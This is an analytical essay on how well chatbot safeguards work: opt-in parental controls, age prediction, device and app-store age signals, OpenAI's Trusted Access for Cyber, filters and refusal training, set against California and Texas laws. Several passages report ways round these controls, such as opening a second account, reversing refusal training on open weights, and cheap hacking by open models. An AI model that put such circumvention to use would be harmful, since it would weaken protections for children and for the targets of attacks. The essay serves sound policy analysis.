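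Parental controls don't apply to adults who intend harm. Some adults choose to restrict themselves, for example by joining a gambling self-exclusion register, but somebody planning a crime has no reason to. Opt-in controls therefore cover almost no criminal use, however strong they are.

How easily users can open another account matters only if the new account has fewer restrictions than the old one. On ChatGPT, anyone who gives an adult birth date normally starts with adult settings, so a restricted user can avoid the restrictions by opening a second account. If every account started fully restricted, and users had to prove they were eligible to have the restrictions removed, opening a second account wouldn't help them.

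OpenAI and Common Sense Media backed a version of this idea in a proposed California ballot measure. The *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required AI companies to apply safeguards whenever they couldn't determine a user's age. The two organisations halted the effort, and California's legislature took up parts of the framework instead, according to a California Assembly analysis. The drawback is that adults would have to prove their age or accept a service designed for children.

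### How far behind open-weight models are

How good a substitute must be depends on what the user wants from it. A teenager who wants a companion, or something to write an essay, might be satisfied with last year's technology, which many services offer. An attacker who needs the best available hacking ability has fewer choices.

Both can turn to open-weight models. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it, run it on their own or a rented computer, and modify it. The user needs no account with the developer, so the developer cannot apply account-level controls. A teenager is more likely to use an open-weight model through a small companion site than to install one.

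By one measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones at the start of December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a combined index of tests and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

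Other estimates are mostly larger. For January to May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which pooled results from 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, so the smaller figures could understate the gap.

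In hacking ability, open-weight models seem to be about half a year behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute compared the two on short security tasks and long simulated attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a gap of six to seven months on its own measure.

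Open models can already do real damage at low cost. According to the same Epoch AI page, an open model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's older models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

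Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor every copy, ban users or withdraw the model. Strict controls on a closed model's hacking ability therefore mostly delay attackers until they can get similar abilities without the safeguards. The delay is still valuable because, as AISI points out, defenders can use it to prepare. Defenders can also use open models. Hugging Face, which hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

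### Harm by the hour and harm from one success

Lost sleep, skipped homework and dependence on an artificial companion all plausibly get worse the longer a teenager spends with a chatbot. If harm is proportional to hours, removing a tenth of the hours removes a tenth of the harm, and it doesn't matter that those hours came from casual users. (The benefit would be smaller if heavy users suffer more from each hour.)

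Help with a major cyberattack is different, because a single success can cause most of the damage and the people most likely to succeed are also the least likely to give up. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for such help. Of these, 990 are only curious, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. The other ten are determined, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The ten determined people account for about 91% of the total risk. A control that deters 100 of the curious ones stops a tenth of the users but reduces the risk by less than 1%.

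How much the control reduces risk depends on who gives up. If the 100 people it stopped included one of the ten determined people, the risk would fall by about 10%. The evidence on age checks, VPNs and gambling registers gives little reason to expect it to stop even one of them.

Repeated attempts weaken a control further. If each attempt to get a dangerous answer has a one-in-five chance of working, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 98.8% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking two of the 20 attempts lowers that only to 98.2%.

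A teenager in a suicidal crisis is also at risk from a single conversation, but repeated conversations give the control more chances to work, because an alert has to reach a parent only once. If each of 20 conversations had a 10% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of at least one would be 88%. This again assumes the chances are independent, which is optimistic because every alert fails if no parent has linked an account. An alert that comes after the twentieth conversation may also be too late.

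### Whether opt-in controls are worth having

Opt-in controls are most useful to the families who want them. A parent knows things about a child that no age-prediction system can infer, and may decide that one 16-year-old needs no time limit while another shouldn't be chatting at two in the morning. The controls hinder casual users and can alert a parent to a problem nobody else has noticed. They probably cost a company little to offer, and they don't restrict adults. A control used alongside other safeguards can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop most misuse.

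But a control that fails unnoticed can be worse than none, because a parent who expects an alert may stop asking questions. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* warns that the product could give parents "false confidence" in guardrails that often don't work.

Supporters can reply that even mediocre alerts would make up for a small loss of vigilance. Suppose parents would notice 40% of crises on their own, but those who rely on alerts relax and notice only 30%. To break even, the alerts would have to catch one in seven of the crises those parents miss. That is a modest requirement, but testers of ChatGPT received so few alerts that it's unclear whether the product meets it. Nobody has measured how much parents relax, either.

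Opt-in controls also move work, and potentially blame, from companies to parents. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point about social media when he signed a set of child-safety laws in September 2026, saying that parents "can't compete" with the engineering and the algorithms (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

A company can offer parental tools and also make its default settings safe, as OpenAI has tried to do. But critics worry that lawmakers and the public will accept the tools as a substitute for safe defaults, which are harder to achieve. Child-safety experts told Engadget that OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before products like ChatGPT for Teens are given the benefit of the doubt.

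The third objection is that children without an engaged parent get the least protection. Their parents may be overstretched or absent, or may themselves be the danger. Supporters can fairly reply that this is a reason to strengthen the default settings, and that taking the tools away from other families would help nobody. But a child whose account lists a false adult age may not get those defaults either.

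These objections are strong when a company or government treats opt-in controls as the main protection. They are much weaker when the controls supplement defaults that work without a parent and the company is honest about what the controls miss.

### What a chatbot company can see

For the most dangerous requests, account controls matter less on chatbots than on social media, because a chatbot company can examine each request and reply and refuse dangerous ones whatever age is on the account. A teenager who lies about being 18 avoids the teenage settings but is still subject to the filters that apply to everybody. By contrast, a broadband filter can often detect only the name of a site, and a pornography site shows the same films to everyone it lets in.

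Some requests, however, are harmful only when they come from certain people. Advice on fasting may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, so the company still needs some idea of the user's age. Someone trying to repair a software flaw and someone trying to exploit it may ask the same question in the same words, and knowing their ages wouldn't help tell them apart because both are probably adults.

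### Six layers compared

The table compares six layers by what a user has to defeat. The last column covers the California and Texas laws of 2025 and 2026 described below.

| Layer | What the user has to get past | Current example | Privacy cost | Law requiring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account setting | A restriction on one account | Parental controls on ChatGPT | A parent learns something about the teenager's chats | California SB 1119 |
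| Default-on age prediction | A judgement based on behaviour | ChatGPT for Teens | The company analyses adults' behaviour too, and some adults have to send a selfie or identity document | None specifically |
| Device or app-store age signal | The age recorded on a device or store account | Apple's and Google's age-range tools for developers | Apps learn the user's age range, and a store may collect proof of age | California AB 1043, Texas SB 2420 |
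| Identity-checked access to dangerous abilities | A check on who the user is | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | The company can tie sensitive work to a known person | None |
| Provider-side filter | Software that examines requests and replies | OpenAI's blocks on requests to deploy malware | The company scans conversations, and staff may read some | California SB 243 and SB 1119, for certain harms |
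| Change to training | The model's own tendency to refuse, or its lack of knowledge | Refusals by DeepSeek V4-Pro | None for the user | None specifically |

A user can get round the account setting by opening a new account, which also makes age prediction start again. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rules out enforcing a minimum age by judging age from behaviour, because this method can't work at sign-up. The account setting and age prediction also work only within one company's service.

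A change to training is the only one of the six that stays with a model after someone downloads it. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, so the change may not last. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's security tasks, but the refusals barely slowed the testers down. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be harder to undo, but it can make the model less useful to people with good reasons to ask about that material.

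### Age signals from devices and app stores

An age signal from a phone works a little like a gambling register. The phone's operating system or app store holds one record of the user's age and passes it to apps, so the restriction still applies when a child switches from one chatbot app to another. Opening a new chatbot account on the same phone doesn't change the recorded age.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), passed in 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Alajaji, 2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*). It requires developers to request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store when someone downloads and opens an app (legislative digest, CalMatters, 2026). As passed, the Act has the account holder state the user's age when setting up the device and doesn't require proof, so it will work best when a parent sets up the phone.

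Texas's App Store Accountability Act (SB 2420) requires app stores to verify ages by "commercially reasonable methods" and to link a minor's account to a parent's. A parent must approve each download, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. The law covers all kinds of apps, including chatbots. Apple and Google built tools that pass an age range to developers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*.

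A district court blocked the Texas law on free-speech grounds before it could take effect. On 4 June 2026 the federal appeals court for the region, the Fifth Circuit (2026), lifted the block while the appeal continues and said that Texas was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026).

The stronger check intrudes more on privacy. A stated age bracket reveals little, but anyone can state a false one. Verifying every user's age makes lying harder, but it may require proof of age from adults who only want a weather app. Even the Californian version has drawn objections. In *A.B. 1043’s Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Tsukayama (2026) argues that lawmakers can make the internet safer without sacrificing privacy and free speech.

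Device signals also have gaps. They don't help when a child uses an adult's phone, and a law about app downloads may not cover a chatbot that opens in a web browser. California's lawmakers passed a bill in 2026, AB 1856, that exempts Linux and other open-source software, according to TechSpot's *California exempts Linux and open-source software from new age verification law*. The exemption probably matters little for most teenagers, who use ordinary phones, but more for technically skilled ones.

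Brown and colleagues argue that device-based checks on adult sites could reduce the use of VPNs, because sites would get the user's age from the device wherever it appeared to be. These checks would not stop people from moving to sites that ignore the law. The same limit applies to chatbots, since a small companion site that only asks users to tick a box could also ignore the device's age signal. Ofcom says no single method eliminates circumvention, and it wants protections at several levels, including app stores, operating systems and devices.

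### Identity checks for dangerous abilities

OpenAI restricts help with hacking by default, so a user can't escape the restrictions by opening a second account. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, ordinary users get a model that refuses many security requests, while security professionals who pass a check get fewer refusals (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

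The scheme has more than one level, and the more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to a smaller group of highly verified defenders. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that OpenAI said it would still block help, even for verified users, with stealing credentials, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems.

Attackers could still borrow or steal a verified account, just as Chinese children can play on an adult's account. From June 2026 OpenAI required approved users to have phishing-resistant logins, which should make theft harder but won't stop people from lending their accounts. A dishonest professional could also pass the check. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often any of this happens.

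This layer suits single-event harm better than parental controls do, because it restrains everyone who hasn't been approved. It also affects far fewer people's privacy than checking every user's age, since only those who want the extra abilities have to identify themselves. Its main weakness is that people without approval can use an open-weight model instead.

### What California's chatbot law changes

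California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours, according to the California Legislature's text. Limiting the reminders to known minors leaves a large gap, because a child who gave a false birth date gets none.

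Its successor, SB 1119, lets companies either apply the child protections to everyone or determine each user's age from the device or app-store signal, using another state law's method if that fails. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The old rules for known minors appear to lapse when SB 1119 takes effect in January, which would leave a gap of about six months.

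Under SB 1119, a child's account starts with a limit of one hour per session and two hours a day. Notifications are off, and so is the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for children aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay locked if no parent has linked an account.

This largely answers the objection that children without an engaged parent get the least protection. If few parents used the controls, more children would keep the strict settings, whereas on most platforms low uptake leaves children with no parental limits. Some teenagers may ask a parent to link accounts in order to loosen the settings, as on Instagram.

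The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who uses three companies' chatbots could spend two hours on each. The law has no shared register to total the time. It does forbid chatbots from encouraging children to get round parental controls or hide their use, a rule earlier kinds of software hardly needed.

Under the law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher's news coverage overstated this requirement, reporting that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. A company must notify a parent, where practicable, if it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in these cases, which helps investigators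 and families but means storing a child's highly sensitive messages.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Companies must have an independent auditor examine their child protections by 2029, or before launch if that is later. Those with revenue under $500 million a year are exempt until 2032, including the small companion sites that teenagers may turn to when a larger service shuts them out.

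None of these controls apply to the use of open-weight models for hacking. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reported that it didn't cover open ones as of August 2026.
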